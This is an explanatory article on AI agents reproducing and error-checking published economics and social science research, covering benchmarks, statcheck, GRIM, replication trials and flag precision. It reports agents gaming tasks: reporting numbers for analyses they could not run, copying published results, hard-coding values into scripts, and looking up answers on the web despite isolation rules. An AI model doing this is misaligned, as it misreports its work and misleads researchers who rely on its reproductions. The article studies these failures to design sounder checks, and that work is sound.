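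The prompt's effect is harder to assess. Codex recognised far fewer impossible tasks with the PDF and the prompt than with the PDF alone. Claude Code recognised slightly more, so its drop from 100% to 70% seems to come from the PDF, not the prompt. There were only ten impossible tasks, each tried three times, so one attempt moves the score by more than three percentage points.

Codex's rise to 74.1% is not good evidence that it ran the code better, because on the other 211 tasks the right answer is the published number, which Codex could read in the PDF. Copying that number would score as well as calculating it. Alizadeh and colleagues think the pressure to agree made Codex persist through errors. That may be true of some tasks, but the scores don't show whether it persisted or copied the number.

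They worry more that an agent will search for an analysis that agrees with the paper. Suppose the code gives an effect of 0.12 with p = .08, while the paper reports 0.18 with p = .03. An agent told to aim for agreement could change the control variables or drop some participants until it reached 0.18, then present the result as a reproduction. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because the code for all its solvable tasks already gives the published answer. Still, an instruction to aim for agreement sounds harmless, and a researcher could easily write something like it in good faith.

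### Testing for memorised papers

An agent might also know the answer from its training data. Alizadeh and colleagues tested for this in three ways.

They first asked the agents to name each paper from its anonymous code and data. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1% of papers, and Codex for none. This is some evidence that the agents weren't relying on memory, but a model could remember a result without being able to name its source. Anonymizing the files also didn't hide the purpose of most studies, since the research questions the agents inferred from them matched those of the human annotators 70% to 74% of the time.

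Alizadeh and colleagues then compared papers published before and after each model's training data ended. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right on the older papers and 96.2% on the newer ones, and Codex scored about 63% on both. If the agents had relied on memory, they should have done worse on the newer papers. By the dates the researchers list, however, only about eight of the 54 papers were published after Claude Code's training data ended.

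Alizadeh and colleagues conclude from their last test that agents can retrieve answers when they know which paper they are working on. They ran Claude Code and Codex on 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that leaves titles and authors visible, and both agents got everything right. With the identifying details removed, Claude Code got 88.9% of tasks right and Codex 76.5%. Removing the details may also have made some packages harder to run, since Codex went from answering every task to failing to answer 16.7% of them.

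### CORE-Bench and REPRO-Bench

Agents have improved quickly. CORE-Bench, released in 2024, tests whether agents can run the code of published papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At first, the best agent got 19% of tasks right on the hardest level. By October 2025, the best score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 51.1%, with Claude Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead of the benchmark's own scaffold. This scored 77.8% with automatic grading, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*, and close to the maximum after Carlini corrected some grading errors by hand. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers say they spent three days validating the result before declaring the benchmark solved.

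Nadgir and colleagues then examined the tasks. They found errors in 15 of the 45, and found that an agent could answer 20 of them from files already in the package, without running the analysis. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent got 100% and the next four got 97.4%. The best agents did equally well on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The scaffold still mattered, as GPT-5.4 got 94.9% of the 39 tasks right in Codex but 51.3% in the benchmark's original scaffold. All these agents could use the web, so they may have looked up some answers.

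*REPRO-Bench* (2025) is harder. It gives the agent the paper and the package for each of 112 social science studies, and the agent must score the study from 1 (not reproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). The score also depends on whether the code does what the paper describes. The best existing agent chose the right score for 21.4% of papers, below the 25% expected from guessing, and an agent built for the task reached 36.6%. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 44.6% in 2026 using GPT-4o, an old model. They also corrected 13 faulty entries, and their agent scored 50.9% on the corrected version, only a little better than the 45.5% it would have scored by giving every paper a 4. No result with a 2026 model appears to have come out, so it is unclear how hard the benchmark still is.

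### Withholding the published results

The evidence supports withholding the published results from the agent until it has finished the run. Giving Claude Code the PDF did little to improve its accuracy and led it to report numbers for analyses that it could not have run.

Besides leaving out the PDF, someone has to remove saved results from the package, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, and block web searches. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 found broken links to its data. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. The instructions should also allow the agent to answer that the task can't be done.

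Agents do need some information from the paper, as the fall in Codex's failures showed. One solution is a workspace like the one Kohler and colleagues designed, which describes the methods but leaves out the results. This should give the agent most of the help that the full paper would, although Alizadeh and colleagues did not test it.

When the agent has finished, the team should save its output and log so that nobody can change them before comparing the numbers. A separate program or agent should do the comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on a sample of 30 papers. It chose the right score for 43.3% of them when different agents ran the code and judged the result, and for 30.0% when one agent did both. The difference is only four papers, but it is in the expected direction.

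If some numbers don't match, it is reasonable to look for a broken path or a missing file and try again, as Xu and Yang's software does. But whoever makes the repair already knows which numbers are wrong and what they should be, so the log should mark every repair made after the comparison, and the team should report how many numbers matched before those repairs.

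## Finding errors and sorting out false alarms

To find mistakes in a paper's code, someone has to compare the paper, the code and the data with one another, because re-running the code doesn't reveal them. This comparison produces a list of *flags*, which are possible errors that nobody has confirmed. Agents can now raise thousands of flags, many of which are false alarms.

### What a check can find

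Some errors can be found by checking the arithmetic in the paper itself. In 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study estimated that people might take in 34,700 nanograms of one chemical a day, and compared this with a US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. It gave the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms. The correct figure is 420,000, so the estimated intake was about 8% of the limit, not 83%.

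Other errors appear only when someone compares the code with the text. The article may say that a regression controls for income when the code leaves income out, or the code may calculate standard errors differently than the article describes.

Mistakes in preparing the data are harder to spot. Suppose a researcher merges a table of people with a table of regions, and the second table accidentally lists every region four times. Each person then appears four times in the merged data. The estimate stays the same, but its standard error halves because the software counts each copy as a separate person. An estimate that was 1.2 times its standard error (p = .23) is now 2.4 times its standard error (p = .016).

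Wrong exclusions can also go unnoticed for years. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank slightly, on average, when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin showed in 2013 that a spreadsheet formula had left out five countries. They recalculated average growth at that debt level as 2.2%, not −0.1%. The formula accounted for only about 0.3 points of that gap, and most of the rest came from which years Reinhart and Rogoff included and how they weighted countries.

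A check can also find results that depend on a few observations, even when nobody made a mistake. If 49 firms grow by 1% and one grows by 200%, average growth is about 5%, but only 1% without that one firm.

### statcheck and GRIM

Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote *statcheck*, a program that checks p-values using only the published paper. It searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03", and recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. In this example, a statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom (two groups with 30 people in all) gives a two-sided p-value of .068. Rounding can't explain the gap, because any statistic between 1.895 and 1.905 gives a p-value between .067 and .069. The discrepancy matters because the reported value is below .05 and the recalculated one is above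 it.

But the authors may have run a one-sided test, which would halve the p-value to .034, and that rounds to the published .03. statcheck looks for words such as "one-tailed" to allow for this. It can still raise a false alarm when, for example, authors have adjusted a p-value for multiple tests. It also can't show which of the three numbers is wrong.

Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the articles that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that didn't match its reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, and one in eight contained a mismatch that might have changed the conclusion.

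Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the *GRIM* test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) to check reported averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper reports that 30 people gave an average answer of 2.48. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 74 gives an average of 2.47 and 75 gives 2.50, so no set of 30 answers can average 2.48.

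Again, there may be an innocent explanation. If one person skipped the question, 29 answers adding up to 72 average 2.48. If each person's score is the average of two questions, there are 60 answers, and a total of 149 also gives 2.48. The test becomes less useful as samples grow. With 30 people, only 30 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so the test would catch about 70% of random errors. It catches none with 100 or more people, because every two-decimal average is then possible.

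Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible average in 36 of them. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles, received nine data sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

### Coding errors in the replication games

The Institute for Replication holds *replication games*, one-day events at which small teams check published studies in their own field. For *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2026), teams from the games and others recruited by the institute's editors examined 110 articles that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023.

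More than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting small problems such as broken file paths. The error rate was 26% in the 79 economics articles and 16% in the 31 political science articles. With samples this small, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in four if the true rates were equal.

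The major errors included data sets with many duplicated observations and a treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations. In some studies, the code used a different model from the one in the article. One error involved a difference-in-differences model, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change over time in places that adopted it with the change in places that did not. The equation left out part of this comparison, which can, for example, make a gap that existed before the policy look like an effect of the policy.

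Not all of these errors changed a conclusion, but the true rate is probably above 25%, as Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues acknowledge. Only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and cleaning code, so the teams usually could not check how the authors had prepared the data. The journals all require data sharing, and most employ an editor to enforce it, so the rate may be higher at other journals.

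### The 2024 trial with ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether AI helps people find errors is a randomised trial, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026). The trial used ChatGPT at seven events between February and November 2024, so it is evidence about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not current agents.

The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, then assigned each team to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's direction. Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the code or the data. They had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance. Every team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the results and knew of undisclosed errors in two of the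 studies at each event.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the claim, for instance by changing the main variables. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams assisted by ChatGPT. The raw difference is only just significant (p = .049), but it is clearer after adjusting for the event, the software and the team's experience (p = .006). Human-only teams that used Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group. The trial used only 12 studies, so a few papers with many errors could strongly influence these averages.

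The trial does not show why ChatGPT seems to have hurt performance. People may have relied on it too much, and those without it may have tried harder because they knew others had it.

Every kind of team missed most of the known errors, with an average miss rate of about 85%. The AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than the human-only teams, which suggests that even the human-only teams missed more than three-quarters. On average, teams found about 1.9 real errors and made 0.68 false detections. False detections did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the AI-led teams' main weakness was finding too few errors.

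The 37% reproduction rate is out of date, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call it a lower bound. ChatGPT could run only Python, so the AI-led teams had to run the code it suggested in other languages on their own computers. Current agents work directly with the files, and Claude Code completed 93.4% of reproduction tasks in the tests described in the previous section.

### Checkers since 2024

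Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how fast AI models have improved at finding errors in papers. They generated 1,000 economics papers with AI as part of a project on evaluating government policies, and wrote a codebook of the errors such papers can contain. They also built a benchmark to measure *recall*, the share of real errors that a checker finds. In early 2025, the first reasoning models had a recall of about 30%. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July 2026.

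The 99% recall applies only to papers with one error each and to errors listed in the codebook. Recall falls when a paper has several errors. A checker that flagged every line of every paper would have perfect recall, so whether to trust a flag depends on *precision*, the share of flags that are right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5. They also found that the checkers' confidence scores are too unreliable to show which flags need a human check.

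Finding an error with no hint of where to look may still be harder than testing a suspicion. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on an experiment that Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University ran with economic theory papers. Toda found that AI made it easier to check a possible flaw but could not reliably replace human judgement in finding one.

### What 3,460 flagged articles mean

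*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, by Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), is the largest check of this kind so far. They collected 4,452 replication packages for articles published since 2000 in the top five general economics journals. Their workflow runs the original calculations, compares the output with the published findings and tests how sensitive the results are. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

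The number of discrepancies Schwartz and colleagues report is not an error rate. Their abstract and introduction don't say how large a mismatch must be to count as a discrepancy, or how many of the flags a person has confirmed. Some mismatches may be the workflow's own mistakes, and Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow has understood the code. The count may also change, since they describe the work as ongoing, with the calculations for the appendices less complete than those for the articles.

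Even if every flag is right, most could be trivial. If an article and its appendix contain 300 numbers, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of a mismatch, 78% of articles will have at least one. By contrast, narrower checks have found that most results match. Xu and Yang matched every coefficient in the main regression tables for 94.4% of political science papers with usable files. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) describes a check in which the authors' code exactly reproduced 279 of 301 printed estimates.

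A mismatch can also come from the checker's own error. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents rebuilt published analyses, and 271 of the rebuilt estimates did not match the published ones. A second agent reviewed those cases and found errors that were more than minor in 24 of the rebuilt analyses. After corrections, 14 of those 24 matched the published estimates. Without the second review, a team would have counted those 14 papers as failures.

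Schwartz and colleagues also tested 1,908 economics articles for results that depend on very little data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A change that large doesn't always undermine a claim, because small estimates move by large percentages easily. Suppose an estimate is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.10, and removing one unit changes it to −0.01. That is a change of 150%, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the conclusion would be the same. If an estimate of 0.50 with the same standard error fell to −0.05, the claim would be in serious doubt. The 963 articles include both kinds of case, and the affected estimate need not be an article's main result.

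Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the paper, Anthropic does not endorse the results, and at least one author has disclosed other relevant relationships. These ties don't make the results wrong, but Anthropic benefits if people believe that language models can improve published research, which is a good reason for someone independent to check a random sample of the flags.

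### Working out how many flags are right

Suppose a team checks 1,000 papers, of which 100 are seriously wrong. Its checker detects 80% of the wrong papers and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 170 papers, 80 wrong and 90 sound, so only about 47% of the flagged papers are seriously wrong. The 830 unflagged papers include the other 20 that are seriously wrong.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

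| Assumption | Wrong papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Checker detects 99% of wrong papers | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| Checker flags only 2% of sound papers | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 25% of papers are seriously wrong | 200 | 75 | 73% |
| 2% of papers are seriously wrong | 16 | 98 | 14% |

Near-perfect detection barely makes the flags more reliable, because the false alarms come from the 900 sound papers. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The checker also does worst in fields where serious errors are rare, so a team shouldn't assume flags will be as reliable in a new field as in the last one.

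The 10% base rate is plausible for leading economics journals. *The Economist* and Refine, a company that checks research, examined 100 papers accepted by the top five journals in the first nine months of 2026. Cowen quotes the report as saying that several AI models and a human reviewer found at least one grave error in one paper in ten. They also flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. At that rate nearly every paper has a flag, so having one is very weak evidence of a grave error.

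The more results a paper reports, the more likely a checker is to raise a false alarm. In a 2017 validation, Nuijten and colleagues found that statcheck correctly passed between 96% and 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. At 96%, a paper with 20 consistent results has a 56% chance of at least one false flag. To keep false alarms to 10% of such papers, a checker could wrongly flag only about one consistent result in 190.

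Few projects have measured how often an AI checker's flags are right. In 2025 Federico Bianchi and colleagues did so for a GPT-5-based checker that looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. People reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker averaged 4.7 flags per paper and flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, according to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. If 83% of all its flags are right, nearly one flag per paper is false.

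### Confirming a flag

Someone has to confirm each flag before anyone relies on it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals. If checking a flagged paper costs as much, the team with 170 flagged papers will spend about $62,000, more than half of it on sound papers. The team should therefore start with flags that affect the focal claim.

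1. *State the flag precisely.* "The data cleaning looks unreliable" can't be confirmed or refuted. "The merge in line 212 raises the number of households from 3,104 to 12,416" can.
2. *Check it by another route.* Someone who hasn't read the checker's explanation should count the households before and after the merge.
3. *Look for an innocent explanation.* It may be in a footnote, the appendix, the survey's codebook or a newer version of the package. Here, the data might cover four years and have one row per household per year, in which case the merge is correct.
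4. *Correct only that error and run the analysis again.* If the main estimate moves from 0.18 to 0.17, the error is minor. If it moves to 0.02, the claim has lost its support. Correcting several things at once would hide which one mattered.

The first three steps test whether the error is real, and the fourth tests whether it matters. Reports often don't separate these questions. In the 2024 trial, an error counted as major if it could in theory affect the claim, so some "major" errors might not actually affect it.

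A second AI checker can reduce the work, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a second checker with the same error rates reviews the 170 flagged papers. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it keeps 64 of the 80 wrong papers and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so 88% of the remaining flags are correct. But if it repeats half of the first checker's false alarms, 45 sound papers remain and only 59% of the flags are correct. Two models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same footnote. In both cases, the second check also discards 16 of the wrong papers.

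### Putting it to the authors

Authors often know the innocent explanation for an apparent error. At the Institute for Replication, an editor reviews each finished report, mainly for tone and structure, and the institute then sends it to the original authors before publishing it. The checkers can revise the report after the authors reply, and the institute publishes it together with any response. According to Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, about 95% of the authors contacted replied, and 30% of those who replied wrote a formal response. Roughly two-thirds of the checkers said the exchange improved their report, often because the authors clarified a variable or supplied data. After mediation, some disagreement remained over 23% of the articles.

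The message should contain the precise flag, the code that shows it and the effect on the main estimate. It should ask a question, such as "Does the merge in line 212 duplicate households, or is there a reason for the extra rows?" It should also give a reasonable deadline and avoid any suggestion of misconduct, since a duplicated row isn't evidence of intent. If the authors don't reply, the report can include that, but their silence doesn't confirm the flag.

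Public error-finding projects have learned this partly from their own mistakes. In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, then at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on about 50,000 psychology papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society objected that some of the flags were false and that the posts could damage researchers' reputations.

Volunteers started the Black Spatula Project in late 2024 after the error about kitchen utensils. Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* in March 2025 that the project had checked about 500 papers and was contacting authors privately instead of publishing its flags. About 10% of the flags were false alarms, and the organisers' main difficulty was finding experts to check them. A similar project, YesNoError, had processed more than 37,000 papers and listed flagged ones on its website, although people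 had not yet verified most of the flags. Brown, the co-inventor of GRIM, checked 40 of the flagged papers and found 14 false positives.

A more recent example is *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website that lists 2,035 "problems" in 138 papers by the two economists. Two agents, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper separately. A third agent tried to refute every flag and discarded any it could disprove. The site's account of its method includes no human check and no reply from the authors, so the flags are unconfirmed. In October 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen repeated the totals on his blog under the site's title, which calls the problems errors.

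Some of the flags are disagreements about method. One concerns a study of Danish pensioners that compares the same people at ages 60 to 64 and 70 to 74. The comparison relies on the assumption that their savings would otherwise have looked the same ten years later. A critic can reasonably doubt that assumption, but making it is not an error like a wrong sum.

According to the site, 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim. That might reflect bias in the research, but it could also come from the grading. The third agent rated each problem by how far it undermines the paper's headline claim, and an error that made the claim look weaker would not undermine it. To tell the two explanations apart, people who don't know the papers' conclusions could check a random sample of the flagged problems, including those the third agent discarded or graded as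 minor.

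## Rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description

A checker can also set the authors' code aside and write the analysis from the paper's description. Re-implementation is harder than re-running code because the checker has to work out every step that the paper leaves out, but it is also more informative. For example, if the authors' code contains the faulty merge from the previous section, a checker who builds the data set from the paper's description, with one row per household, will get a standard error twice as large as the published one, which reveals the mistake.

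If the rebuilt numbers match the published ones, the paper describes its analysis well enough for a reader to reproduce the results. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the problem may be in the paper, the data or the checker's work.

People find this hard too. Miske and colleagues did much worse on papers that came without code, but those were different papers from the ones with code. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The reliability of replications*. They had 85 teams reproduce the same study of immigration and policy preferences, randomly assigning some to get the code and others to get only a description of the methods and results. With the code, 95.7% of the results matched the original in sign and in whether they were statistically significant, against 89.3% without it. Even after accounting for the teams' mistakes, they found that only the teams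 with the code were reliably successful.

### From the paper to a blank table

Kohler and colleagues automated this test for 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication had already fully reproduced all 48, so the published numbers do follow from the authors' data and code. The pipeline works as follows:

1. *Extract the methods.* A language model reads the whole paper and describes the research question, the data, the cleaning steps and the model behind each column of each table. Its instructions forbid it to include any results, even the direction of an effect, and a check of the table descriptions looks for stray numerals.
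2. *Blank out the results.* Another model reads images of the published tables and records every cell. The pipeline keeps one full copy for grading and deletes the values and significance stars from a second copy. In a manual check of 24 tables, the only errors were small ones in the later decimals, in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages.
3. *Isolate the agent.* The agent gets the description, the blank tables and the least processed data in the package. It writes a separate Python script to fill in each table.
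4. *Compare cell by cell.* A program, not an LLM judge, compares the two tables. A cell gets an A if it is within 2% of the published value, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. Anything further away, or with the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing cell gets an F.
5. *Trace each discrepancy.* For cells graded B or lower, a different agent compares the authors' code with the rebuilt code and finds where they diverge. It then attributes the difference to missing data, to the paper, to the extracted description or to the agent that rebuilt the analysis.

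### Auditing for leaked answers

The paper and the original code stayed on the same computer as the agent, outside its workspace, so the isolation depended partly on the agent following the rules. Kohler and colleagues used a script to list every file path and web address in the agent's logs and mark each as allowed or forbidden. They also used a language model to check each log for signs that the agent had looked up the paper, its results or its code. The model raised too many alarms, so the team inspected the serious cases by hand and repeated any run with a confirmed breach.

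Another audit looked for *hard-coding*, which means typing a result into a script instead of calculating it. For example, a script might run a regression and then write 0.27 into the table whatever the regression returned. A language model searched the agents' scripts for such numbers and rated 293 runs clean and 42 less than clean. On a scale where an A is worth 5 points, the clean runs averaged 3.03 and the others 2.55, so hard-coding does not seem to have raised the grades. But agents may hard-code when they are stuck, in which case their grades might have been even lower without it.

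Logs alone are not enough to tell whether a model remembers a paper from its training data. Kohler and colleagues therefore tested five papers from the *Economic Journal* published before August 2025, when the models' training data ended, and five published later. The agents did slightly better on the later papers, but the difference was not significant. This is reassuring, though ten papers are too few to rule out a modest effect of memory. Translating the analysis into Python also makes memory less useful, since most of the original code was in Stata or R and none was in Python.

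Newer models may look up the answers to a replication task. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents had to rebuild AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. Most agents did badly on the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on it, but only because it looked up known structures instead of rebuilding the tool.

### How close the rebuilt numbers came

Between 78% and 91% of the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the published ones, depending on the agent. The latest version of the paper gives the lower figure as 75%. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right 68% of the time.

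These percentages leave out the coefficients the agents failed to produce. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in an open-source scaffold called OpenCode, produced 81% of the coefficients and got the sign right for 91% of those, or about 74% of all the coefficients in the papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 filled in more of the tables (72% of all cells, against 64%), and the paper-level ranking of agents changes if missing cells count as failures.

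More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell inside the original 95% confidence intervals, as did more than half of the worst agent's. This test is lenient because a confidence interval allows for differences between samples, and the agents used the same sample as the original study. If a paper reports an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.396. A rebuilt estimate of 0.01 would fall inside it, despite being one twentieth of the published effect.

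The grades are stricter. The best agents averaged an A on just over a fifth of the tables, and an A or B on more than 60%.

### Scaffolds, cost and repeated runs

GPT-5.4 got 91% of signs right in OpenCode but 78% in mini-SWE-agent, another open-source scaffold. The OpenCode set-up made more than twice as many tool calls as any other and was the slowest and most expensive. Extra effort may explain its lead, but the evidence is weak. Across all runs on the same paper, each doubling of the text an agent generated was associated with a grade 0.17 points higher. Among runs by the same agent, the difference was 0.10 points, barely distinguishable from zero.

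Results also vary between runs of the same agent on the same paper. Kohler and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex three times each on 20 papers. For more than 80% of tables, the best and worst grades were at most one letter apart. Individual coefficients were much less stable. In the April 2026 version of the paper, about half of the repeated estimates differed between two runs by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. The latest version gives 25% to 32%, which fits better with how often the rebuilt estimates fell inside the original interval.

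Even at the lower rate, about five or six coefficients in a table of 20 would change that much from one run to the next. The data are identical in every run, so the changes must come from the agent's choices rather than sampling error. A team that runs an agent once and finds a mismatch should run it several more times before blaming the paper, and should report all the runs.

### A missing party code

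One paper in the *Economic Journal* used data that recorded each politician's party as a number, but the paper did not list which number stood for which party. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. Claude Code's guess was reasonable, since many data sets on the US Congress use 100 for Democrats.

For example, suppose that Democrats co-sponsor 30 bills a year on average and Republicans 22. A regression with the correct party codes gives an effect of +8 for being a Democrat, but with the codes swapped it gives −8. The program still runs without an error, and the rest of the table may look normal, because swapping the codes of a simple two-party control variable does not change the other estimates. In the real case, Claude Code's table got a C and OpenCode's a B.

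The same thing happened with a survey in which codes A4 and A5 meant support for the Democrats, but Claude Code chose A1 and A2. Another paper didn't specify which version of an F-statistic it used. Claude Code used a Python library's default, while OpenCode computed by hand the version that the authors' Stata command prints.

A better agent is more likely to guess correctly when a paper omits details of its analysis. That helps someone who wants to reproduce the number, but it makes a successful rebuild weaker evidence that the paper's description is complete. Several agents that guess differently when rebuilding the same table may reveal more about what the paper leaves out than one agent that guesses correctly.

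### How much of the blame falls on papers

Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of discrepancies to papers that left out details of the analysis or contradicted the code. Mistakes by the rebuilding agents came second, and accounted for a fairly small share when the agents were the strongest ones.

There is good evidence that the discrepancies are real, but weaker evidence about who caused them. People reviewed 53 discrepancies from four short papers and confirmed that 49 were meaningful. They agreed with the stated cause for 33 of the 49, disagreed for 6 and were unsure about 10. When two people judged the same 27 cases, they chose the same answer about the cause only 13 times. In a sample of 334 discrepancies, the share attributed to the rebuilding agent also varied by model, from 32.6% with GPT-5.4 to 44.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. Both figures are below half, which still supports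 the claim that most errors start outside the agent, but by a smaller margin than the main analysis suggests.

### Retrying until the numbers match

In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) built a system without this isolation. It writes code, compares the output with the published table, gets a report on the differences and tries again, up to 100 times. They tested it on a 1996 sociology paper by Bethany Bryson about the kinds of music Americans dislike.

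The system's best match to the paper's main table scored 74 out of 100 on attempt 18, and none of the next 82 attempts improved on it. In the first model, the rebuilt effect of education was −0.332 from 758 people, compared with the published −0.322 from 787. Bryson's paper did not explain how to identify Hispanic respondents, and on attempt 3 the system coded the Hispanic variable as missing for 93% of people. This cut the sample for one model to 37 and reversed the signs of two other effects.

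Two students rebuilt the same three tables and one figure by hand in about 45 hours. The system cost about $55 for all four, and Kubota and colleagues judge its results comparable to the students' and sometimes better. The students warned that when variables are unclear, people are tempted into "force-fitting", or adjusting definitions until the numbers agree.

The system has the same weakness by design. If a wrong analysis has a 3% chance of landing close to the published result, 100 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one close match. Real attempts build on one another, so the exact figure doesn't apply, but a match on attempt 80 is much weaker evidence than one on attempt 1. Kubota and colleagues argue that trial and error is still useful because it exposes what the paper left out. That is a good reason to keep the reports on failed attempts, but the best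 score should not count as a reproduction.

### One claim from each of 180 studies

While Kohler and colleagues rebuilt whole tables, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies. The agent received the claim in plain words, the data and the full paper, including its results, but not the original code. It had to commit to one analysis, and its instructions forbade copying a statistic from the paper. Holtdirk and colleagues ran it five times per study, averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority verdict on the claim. Each run could cost at most $5.

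| Analyst | Studies with a usable result | Effect size within 0.05 of Cohen's d | Within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 169 | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 34% | 58% | 81% |
| GLM-5.1 | 170 | 31% | 55% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, studies that people had also reanalysed | 82 | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| Human reanalysts, same studies | 82 | 28% | 66% | 83% |

The 24% looks very low next to Kohler's results, partly because it comes from a much stricter test. In a study of 206 people, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.14. A tolerance of 0.05 is about a third of that, while any estimate within 0.27 would fall inside Kohler's confidence interval.

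The sample also includes studies whose original data were unavailable. For these, the agent analysed data from a replication, so a perfect analysis would usually give a different number from the published one. The agent matched 40% of effect sizes in the 82 studies in the lower rows, most of which had their original data, which leaves only about 8 matches among the other 87 studies.

The 80% is hard to read as a measure of skill because every study had reported that its claim was supported. An agent that endorsed every claim without opening the data would have scored 100%, and an agent that correctly rejected a false claim would have lost marks.

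Some mistakes were reporting errors. In nine runs, the agent reported the result of a rank test as a z-score, which produced an effect size of about 40,000. Holtdirk and colleagues reviewed every run with an effect size above 10 and excluded 20 of 6,300 runs. This check would have missed a similar error that produced an effect size of 0.9.

### Why removing the methods section barely mattered

Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test with the methods section removed from each paper, and again with only the abstract. The share of effect sizes within 0.05 was 24% with the full paper, 24% without the methods and 22% with the abstract alone. At the looser tolerance, the shares were 50%, 52% and 46%. None of the differences was significant.

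They suggest that the agent relies on the claim and the structure of the data, and that further detail changes little once the agent has found a plausible way to connect the two. This makes sense where authors share a cleaned file. If the file has one row per participant, one column for the treatment and one for the outcome, it already reflects much of what the methods section describes.

The test also had little room to show a difference. About half of the sample produced almost no close matches even with the full paper, so removing the methods section could hardly make their results worse. A single main effect also needs fewer instructions than a table with several columns of control variables. When Kohler and colleagues replaced their detailed description with ordinary prose for ten papers, the coefficients were about as close as before, but the grades for whole papers fell by about a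 third of a letter.

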